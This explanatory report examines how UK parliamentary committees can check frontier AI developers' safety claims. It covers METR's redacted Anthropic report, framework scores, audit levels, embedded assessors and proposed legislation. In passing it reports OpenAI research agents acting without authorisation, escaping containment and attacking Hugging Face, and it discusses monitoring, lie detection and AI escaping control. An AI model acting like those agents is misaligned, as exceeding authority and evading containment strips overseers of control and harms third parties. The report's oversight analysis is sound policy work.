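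AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". This is therefore not full recursive self-improvement, though that may be coming. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

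### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR added that some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

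The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, forecasts, details of bottlenecks, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which is how much more a developer gets from the same computing power by using better methods. Legislators deciding how urgently to act would particularly want to know about bottlenecks, but they have to rely on METR's statement that it found none.

Anthropic also dropped part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The figure would have interested any committee that had heard a developer call safety its priority.

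One case already shows how much a private document can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added privately that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

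Anthropic's public statement was not a lie, because it was consistent with the company's central estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. A legislator who read only the public statement would have been more reassured than Anthropic was.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still believe that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Data on unreleased models make that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

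### The committee's request and Anthropic's refusal

Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, on 27 November. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne wanted the full METR report by 4 December or a reason for each redaction.

Three days later Byrne raised the subject with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had just told MPs that developers should be transparent about what they know and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted evidence about "how it is using AI to keep AI safe". Byrne misdescribed the report, which concerned AI's effect on the speed of research. Burnham answered that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including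 Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene. His principles leave open whether Parliament should see what the independent experts see.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) told Byrne that the company could provide neither the full report nor the omitted information, because the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. White called METR's findings serious, accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and said Anthropic would continue to assess this trade-off. Byrne had asked for an explanation of each redaction, but White gave one general reason for all of them.

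Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee. He said the public had a strong interest in knowing how fast AI was advancing and how much it was contributing to its own improvement, and that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

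On 5 December the new deadline was six days away. Byrne had asked for the report without threatening to use the committee's power to order documents. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could order White to produce the report, provided White is in Britain. White could reply that the document belongs to the American parent company. The committee would then have to decide whether to seek a contempt ruling against a local manager over a decision that was probably made in California. It would find it just as hard to compel METR, which is based in Berkeley.

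Congress doesn't have this problem, because it can subpoena both Anthropic and METR. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should ask for the full report and everything else the company and its chief executive know about the subject. That request is better than Byrne's in one respect, because METR could include only what it had seen, and Anthropic had been free to refuse METR's individual requests for data.

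### Secrecy from rivals and secrecy from legislators

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for keeping some of this from other developers. If the report reveals which new methods produced the largest gains, competitors could adopt them, and everyone would build more powerful models sooner. That would be bad for the public as well as for Anthropic if safety researchers are already struggling to keep up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on these grounds, in a post reported by the Associated Press and cited by Brinsa. He too admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

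However, the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a particular one serves. The safety argument is also stronger for some material than others. Details of a bottleneck might help a competitor decide where to spend its money. A forecast of when AI will lead most of Anthropic's research would be much less useful to a competitor trying to get there, but it might be the most important thing for a legislator to know.

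Legislators cannot settle much without the hidden evidence, because people who doubt there is a problem can cite the estimate of 1.1 and people who are alarmed can cite 2.9. METR chose a figure of about two partly because of evidence the public cannot see, and it says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That judgement may well be sound. METR disclosed, for example, that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. But METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A parliamentary committee has no such access to lose, which is a good reason to let it see the evidence too.

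A confidential copy would address the reason White gave, because that reason concerned other developers and MPs do not build AI models. Commons committees already accept some written evidence in confidence. Anthropic might still worry that a member or an official would leak the report, since a leaked method cannot be made secret again. It might also worry that the committee itself would publish it. Committees generally keep the right to publish evidence they receive, and the culture committee published the Facebook documents despite the company's objections and a court seal. A promise from Byrne would offer some assurance, though a formal committee decision to keep the report private would offer more. Anthropic could also let members read the report under supervision without giving them a copy.

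MPs would need help to understand the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Eleven MPs would not do better by reading it for an afternoon in a reading room. They could bring a technical adviser with no ties to a developer and concentrate on narrower questions, such as whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether any redaction seems to protect Anthropic from embarrassment.

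Committee members would also need permission to tell the public what they concluded. Otherwise, members who read something alarming would have to vote on it without being able to explain their votes, and Anthropic could say that Parliament had seen the evidence. The parties could agree beforehand that the committee may publish its answers to those narrower questions without the technical details.

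The government's own experts at AISI could also read the report and advise the committee. They have the technical knowledge that MPs lack, and White's letter praises Anthropic's partnership with them. But AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing.

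If METR is right about the pace of progress, a legal fight as long as the Senate's with Backpage would span as much progress as Anthropic earlier made in about twenty months. By the time the committee obtained the report, Anthropic would have long since replaced the models it covered. Most of the secrets in it would probably also be worth less to competitors by then, so Anthropic could offer now to publish the redacted evidence after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, and let MPs read it in confidence until then.

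## How can a committee check a claim that a developer is prepared?

If Anthropic let MPs read the full METR report, they could check one claim, about the speed of research at one company. Developers make many other claims about their preparedness, and there is no such report for most of them, so a committee has to combine other evidence to check them.

A committee should start by making the developer state a specific claim, such as that a named organisation tested a named model before a certain date, because "well prepared" is too vague to check. Six kinds of evidence might help the committee check a specific claim.

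| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's word | Facts that only insiders know | The company, which also chooses the witness | An accurate statement can leave out the most important fact |
| Safety framework | What the company has promised to do about a dangerous model | The company, which can rewrite it | Staff may do less than the text requires, or more |
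| System card | The tests that the company reports for a released model | The company | It may omit methods, testers' names or bad results |
| Former employees | How people inside made decisions | The witness, within any confidentiality agreement | Their knowledge goes out of date |
| Government testing body | What a model could do when officials tested it | The government, if the developer grants access | Silence may mean a good result, a bad result or no test |
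| Independent audit | Whether the company's systems and records match its claims | The auditor, on terms the company has accepted | A correct finding about one system may not hold for the rest of the company |

A developer writes its own statements, frameworks and system cards, and it usually sets the terms of access for officials or auditors. Former employees are more independent, but Adler's first-hand knowledge of OpenAI was nearly two years old when he spoke to MPs.

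A committee can learn a lot without inside access by comparing a company's documents with each other. For example, xAI promised in its safety framework to share its test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a system card.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had agreed to publish one at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted areas:

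- identifying risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet
- analysing risks, which includes stating how much risk is acceptable
- treating risks, through security, safeguards and monitoring
- governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision

Each company received one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% if the text could hardly be better. A score of 50% meant decent information with important gaps. Companies lost marks for writing "may" where they could have written "will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score. The table gives the results for the four developers that British MPs questioned.

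| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

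The lowest overall score was 8%, for Cohere. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The bottom row is more useful to a committee because it shows that a company would score 54% if it copied the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. A witness therefore cannot easily argue that stronger promises are impractical.

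The ranking deserves less weight. Only one point separates Anthropic and OpenAI, and scoring involves judgement. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of safety practices, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

Companies scored poorly in some of the areas that mattered most in the summer of 2026. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Nine companies scored zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely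 such harm would have to be before the company would stop.

For oversight by a committee of the board, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or below. OpenAI has a board committee that can demand information from managers and reverse their decisions. Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's framework and receives reports on dangerous capabilities, but the framework does not give it a dedicated risk committee. A legislator who quoted only the 25% would give the wrong impression, because Anthropic scored 75% on a separate criterion for oversight from outside the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust receives the same reports, and the company consults it on policy changes.

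OpenAI's 90% score could overstate its preparedness, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written and could not see what they did. OpenAI's board committee already had these powers in May 2026, when one of the company's teams saw some of the agents' unauthorised activity. Readers cannot learn from the framework whether the board committee heard about that activity, but the committee's minutes might show it.

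The two highest scores are also the most out of date. The researchers assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework. In February 2026 the company replaced it with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The researchers commend Anthropic for explaining the change at length, but the promise had contributed to one of its better scores. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, so a committee that asks whether the company follows its framework should say which one it means.

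Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026. In a statement the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was concerned by the attack and by early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

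OpenAI set that threshold and decided for itself when Astra had crossed it. The version that Stelling and colleagues scored described security measures in detail for "High", the level below, but not for "Critical", the company's most dangerous category. Outsiders therefore had little published text to check OpenAI against when Astra reached "Critical". However, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level, so a committee could ask when work on Astra stopped and when it restarted.

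Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the study, so the researchers scored the newer versions. Google's earlier version named three internal councils that would review safety decisions, which the new one replaces with an "appropriate governance function". The earlier version also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one compares progress only with "historical rates". METR could question whether Anthropic was above or below a factor of two because Anthropic had committed to a number. Google's new wording doesn't allow the same check. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but its new framework says only that it "may" do so. Neither company clearly justified its changes.

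### What an audit would need

Someone independent has to look inside a company to find out whether it does what it has written. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of audits, which it defines as rigorous checks of a developer's safety claims and practices by outsiders with secure access to non-public information. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, later criticised the industry's change of position in California, and Steven Adler is a co-author.

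They describe four levels of assurance, or how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Intentional concealment, and problems in other systems |
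| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and hidden training runs |
| 3. High | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
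| 4. Very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, tests of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, level 3 looked very difficult and level 4 infeasible. The level matters when a witness tells a committee that a company has passed an audit, because a level 1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. The recommendation deserves careful scrutiny because some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. However, the proposal also describes what each level can miss.

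Brundage and colleagues also explain how an audit can be accurate about what it covers and still mislead. The auditor may examine a company's best-known product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere. The company may give a model new tools after the auditor leaves. Combining components that are each safe may create new dangers. A company may also protect its product well but its model weights badly. An audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 could have been accurate without covering the research model that attacked Hugging Face in July.

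Companies resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much access, data and compute auditors need. For three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, the amount of data they had, and their access to the audited model's internals.

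In one task, the auditor had to measure how differently a simple model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large auditors. This makes sense because unfair treatment shows up in a model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different query. On the researchers' scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers raised the average score by about 0.19.

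The last task was to detect lies told by four publicly available language models:

| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |
| Maximum data and access, but new types of lie | 0.67 |

A company that will not open up its model could therefore offer more data instead, which for some questions would be nearly as good. But more data would not be enough for an auditor who needs to know whether the company's answers are genuine, which is often what a sceptical legislator wants to know. The final row also gives reason not to trust a lie detector that has been tested only on familiar lies. The cheating and fairness experiments used very small models, so the exact figures will not apply to frontier systems, but the reasons for the differences probably will.

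Goyal and colleagues point out that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators had six days on the premises, with less time and less access to the model than even a level 1 audit normally provides.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, frontier companies committed to giving outside evaluators more access, similar to an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Evaluators who work inside a developer are called embedded assessors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended that they work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

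OpenAI's first arrangements are more modest. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November, it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The pilots are to examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Apollo is sending six people for four months and, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), may publicly explain the limits of its work.

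Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December and stay for six weeks. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' written reasoning, though Transluce says this is not "employee-level" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can tell the public what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

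Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Judging by Transluce's description of its pilot, he is right about that one.

The most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Hugging Face attack came from such a model, so a similar discovery might never appear in the public report. OpenAI can also ask for redactions. But the board's safety committee will receive the full findings, so legislators will at least know who has an unredacted version.

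Transluce can also take disputes to that board committee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists a government body among those to which assessors could take a concern, but Transluce's published terms don't provide for escalation beyond the board. The government might therefore not find out if the board and the assessors disagreed about a danger.

### "Our models are independently tested before release"

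A witness could easily tell a committee that a developer is prepared, and several developers could defend that claim. Its meaning depends on which models were tested, who tested them, what the testers did, and when.

The company's word alone establishes very little. OpenAI gave a much better answer in a 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). It named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and said the outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. A committee could write to each of these organisations and ask whether that was true. But the answer concerned a model from 2025 and doesn't show what happened with Astra.

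The safety framework would show whether the company has to continue the practice the witness describes. In the SaferAI study, Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% for letting outsiders repeat their tests of dangerous capabilities, and both companies kept the power to decide whether to allow it. No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or help design those tests, and all twelve scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside testers report. The witness may therefore be describing a real practice that the company could drop before its next release.

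The system card should list who tested the model and what they found. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside testers but leave out their names or methods. Even a detailed card is the company's summary, so a committee would need the testing contract to judge how independent the testers were.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with external testers. Under one contract, testers may publish their research only with OpenAI's written approval, and anything they learn from an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. The contract's terms are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct errors, and METR and Apollo Research are among those that have published after such a review. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline,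 and says payment never depends on the result. These terms may be reasonable for commercial testing, but under that contract a tester who found something alarming before release would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public.

"Tested" is ambiguous as well. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's methods and results, and their advice changed the final procedure. They did not repeat the work, which needed infrastructure that few organisations have. Their review was a useful check, but a committee that heard "independently tested" would probably assume that outsiders had run the tests.

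A former employee might know how much time the testers had and whether anyone delayed a release because of what the testers found. That knowledge would be valuable only for releases the person had worked on.

In January 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to say which developers had given AISI early access, though AISI seems the obvious body to check developers' claims for British MPs. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and said that AISI aims to publish results where possible, according to his answer as reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament (2026).

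That is a good reason to withhold results that could help an attacker, but a much weaker reason to withhold a list of which companies had cooperated. Cooperation is not always secret, since OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) had publicised the company's work with AISI four months earlier. The minister's silence most benefits a developer that gave AISI nothing. Parliament also can't assume that a company that cooperated once will do so again, since Anthropic reportedly declined British testing of its latest model in September.

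MPs could get round the refusal by asking each developer for written permission for AISI to confirm whether and when it had access to the developer's models. A company that says its models are independently tested would find it awkward to refuse. AISI's confirmation would not show what it tested or whether the developer acted on the results. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found problems that developers then fixed before release, so access can make a practical difference.

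An auditor with level 2 access could establish much more by repeating a sample of the company's tests, checking that the model on sale is the one the testers saw, and using internal records to find out whether the company followed its own rules for release. The auditor could still miss problems outside the sample.

Even if all of this evidence supported the witness, the company might still be unprepared, because the claim covers only testing before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo provides embedded evaluations, so it benefits if people accept this argument, but the argument is correct for a research model that had no release date.

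### Questions with checkable answers

OpenAI recommends in its guidance on outside evaluations that reports specify which claim a test was designed to examine. A committee could be equally specific by asking questions that call for a name, a date, a number or a yes or no, and by requesting the document needed to check each answer.

| Question | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Which outside organisations tested this model, on what dates, and which versions did they receive? | The testing agreements and the access logs |
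| Did the company change the model or its safeguards between the last outside test and release? | The release record, with the version numbers |
| Could the company block or edit the testers' findings, and did it? | The contract's publication clause and the testers' original report |
| Did AISI have access before release? | A letter from AISI, sent with the developer's written permission |
| When did staff first use the model internally, and had any outsider tested it by then? | The internal deployment log and the testers' start dates |
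| Which result would have stopped the release, and did the company choose it before the test? | The dated test plan and the framework in force that day |
| Did the board's safety committee see the results before release, and did it object? | The committee's minutes and the papers it received |
| If the model reached a level at which the company had promised to halt development, when did work stop and restart? | The training logs and the signed decision to resume |

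## Who is accountable when a safeguard is missing?

A British parliamentary committee might find that a developer had broken no law, even if the company's testing contracts, access logs and board minutes showed that it had tested a dangerous model badly and restarted it too soon. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth*, its report of 18 November 2026, that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

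The committee divides responsibility between the government and developers. Decisions about how much risk society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", so ministers could no longer let developers set their own limits. Developers would have a legal duty to prevent harm.

### The ten gaps

The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules. The table shows who fills each one voluntarily and who would have to act if Parliament closed it.

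| What is missing | Who acts now, by choice | Who would have to act under a law |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of acceptable harm and risk | Each developer, in its safety framework | The government, answering to Parliament |
| A legal power to obtain models for testing | Developers that give AISI access | Developers, when officials ask |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers that invite assessors in and negotiate the terms | Developers, which would have to open their records |
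| Adequate controls on training, internal deployment and containment | Developers' own research and security staff | Developers, under rules that someone could enforce |
| Evidence of safety before release | Developers that publish system cards | Developers, before each release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Developers that own up, and victims that go public | Developers |
| A power to restrict or halt deployment | The developer's managers | A regulator or a minister |
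| Adequate safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The developer, before it publishes a model's weights | The developer, to a standard it did not write |
| Adequate liability and redress | Companies that choose to help their victims | Whoever the law makes liable |
| Adequate protection for whistleblowers | Employees who risk their careers | Employers, which could not punish them |

Most of the other gaps are hard to close without a definition of acceptable risk, because inspectors need to know which test results are bad enough to matter. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic aircraft system failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that an AI model meets such a standard, since nobody can list all the ways it might fail. But a government could still state what chance of a thousand deaths it considers unacceptable, and require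 developers to explain why they believe they are below it.

A power to obtain models would let AISI test them without the developer's agreement. Anthropic reportedly declined a British test of its latest model in September, which it was free to do. Testing a model is different from verifying a company's claims, so the committee was right to list them separately. For example, AISI could measure how well OpenAI's Astra hacks computers without learning whether OpenAI had stopped work on it as promised.

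The most important gap in the case of the Hugging Face attack concerns internal deployment and containment, because the attack came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee wants containment to be "enforceable". That would be difficult to put into law, because OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about, and Parliament can't sensibly ban unknown flaws. Parliament could require developers to monitor such tests continuously and stop them within hours of an alert.

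Requiring developers to provide evidence of safety before release would shift the burden of proof to them. They can currently release a model unless they find a reason not to, whereas a drug company must first show that its product is safe enough. As with compulsory testing, the hard part is deciding whether a regulator could reject the evidence and block the release. If developers only had to file the evidence, a weak safety case would satisfy the law.

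A power to halt deployment works for models that a developer runs on its own computers, but not for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers in particular are producing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. Any safeguard has to be in place before release, and the company responsible is usually outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could more easily place duties on British businesses that host these models or build products with them.

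Better protection for whistleblowers would depend partly on the other changes. British law already protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to someone's health or safety. An engineer who thinks a model is getting out of control may struggle to rely on this protection if the company has broken no rule and the danger is only predicted. If Parliament created legal duties to test and contain models, the engineer could report a breach of them.

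### A duty to prevent harm

No single kind of law would close all ten gaps, so the committee suggests that Britain may need five approaches together:

- specific laws and regulations for known risks
- a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with protections and remedies for the people affected
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

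The general duty is the most ambitious. Britain has had a similar duty for workplaces since 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and others affected by the work as far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors can charge an employer that neglected an obvious precaution even if no regulation mentioned it. The employer then has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

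Under a duty like this, OpenAI would have had to justify what it did after one of its teams noticed the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. A general duty has a great advantage over a list of rules, because legislators would not have needed to foresee that AI agents might build a message board. But a developer can't be sure in advance what will satisfy a general duty. Inspectors and courts have had decades to learn what a safe building site looks like, and nobody has comparable experience with teams of AI agents. Specific rules would give companies more certainty while inspectors and courts gain that experience.

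The other approaches have clearer limits. Criminal penalties might deter someone who asks a chatbot to plan a bombing, but they do little about agents that attack a company without anyone telling them to. Digital rights mostly help people after something has gone wrong. A convention could cover American and Chinese developers, but only if their governments agree. The committee therefore asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together.

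Somebody would also have to enforce them. AISI has the expertise, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation and technical talent that AISI's work has depended on. That is a good argument for giving enforcement to a separate body. A developer may show AISI a model's worst results because AISI cannot fine it for them, and would probably be more guarded with an inspector who could.

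A separate regulator without AISI's staff would know much less than the companies it regulated. It would therefore want AISI's findings, which would give developers a reason to be guarded with AISI as well. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) already describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Parliament could reduce the problem by giving AISI a legal right of access, so that its work no longer depended on developers' goodwill.

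Americans are having a similar argument about who should regulate. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a new federal agency run by perhaps five commissioners, which might have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation. He would prefer it to be independent of the president, but thinks recent Supreme Court decisions mean Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it so. The president could publicly promise not to remove commissioners without good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

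A rival model comes from finance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, reports that the AI industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms and fines those that break them. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI version might hire experts more easily and update its rules faster than a government department. But it would depend on the AI companies for money, as AISI now depends on them for access.

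### Duties along the supply chain

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its main concern was people already affected by AI, such as women shown in faked sexual images, prisoners profiled by software, and workers flagged by software for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

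The committee found that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, so responsibility falls on the organisation using a system rather than its designer. It also found that powerful developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to their customers. A recruitment firm, for example, might accept a contract that makes it responsible for a model's decisions without knowing how the developer trained the model or being able to change it. The committee holds that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

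The strongest argument for holding developers accountable for what they build is that they choose the training methods, see the test results before anyone else, and can change the model or decline to release it. Customers can usually only stop buying the product.

*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' summary of its report of 14 September, proposes duties for everyone in the AI supply chain. Companies that design, develop or deploy AI would have to take reasonable care, through due diligence, to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights. How much each company had to do would depend on its role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would also need approval before anyone could supply or use them.

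The Meta and Google break-ins, which happened during tests that Irregular ran, show why graded duties could be useful. If only developers were accountable, a testing firm would have less reason to check its internet connections. A developer that wasn't accountable could hand over a dangerous model with reduced safeguards and ask few questions. If both had duties, each would have to check the other's work, but Parliament would have to specify who is liable when both fail.

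The committee's report makes 20 recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee suggests the European Union's AI Act as a starting point for the due diligence rules. It wants the law to contain broad principles, with the details in codes of practice that officials can update more quickly. Requirements would be lighter for uses such as shopping or planning social events. A single new regulator would enforce the law and could take systems off the market.

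The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends prohibiting both the development and the supply of very powerful AI systems, including superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm or could escape human control. The committee had heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence, at a session where it recalled Stephen Hawking's warning that humans could not compete with an AI that kept redesigning itself and that they "would be superseded".

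A ban on development would apply inside a company, where the Hugging Face attack began. But someone would have to decide whether a system that does not yet exist could escape control, and the developer would know more about it than anyone else. The committee leaves the exact list of banned practices to a public consultation. A British ban would have little direct effect on work done in California or China, though it would matter to Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

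The two committees would produce quite different laws. The business committee focuses on frontier models and their developers, while the human rights committee would cover everything from recruitment software to superintelligence. A broad law would help many more people, including those harmed by ordinary systems. But it would also give opponents more to object to, and a new regulator might spend its first years on hiring tools while the most capable models kept improving. If the government can pass only one bill soon, a narrow one on frontier models looks more achievable.

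### Asking governments why the rules are voluntary

Only a government can answer for the absence of a law, although a company can still answer for its own bad decisions. Labour promised binding regulation in its manifesto, but in the King's Speech of July 2024 the British government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and no bill has followed. Developers can fairly be criticised for breaking voluntary promises, but ministers are responsible for choosing to rely on them.

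Chi Onwurah asked about reporting requirements in her House of Commons letter to Kanishka Narayan of 4 September, and about what the Hugging Face attack meant for Britain's AI safety framework. The business committee's November report answers the question about reporting by listing mandatory incident reporting among the things Britain lacks.

Her questions about Matt Clifford also concern accountability. She asked what would keep commercially valuable information from leaking between his roles at ARIA and Anthropic, and whether any conflict of interest would be serious enough to require him to give up one of the roles. A government that relies on companies' goodwill needs to show that it judges them independently.

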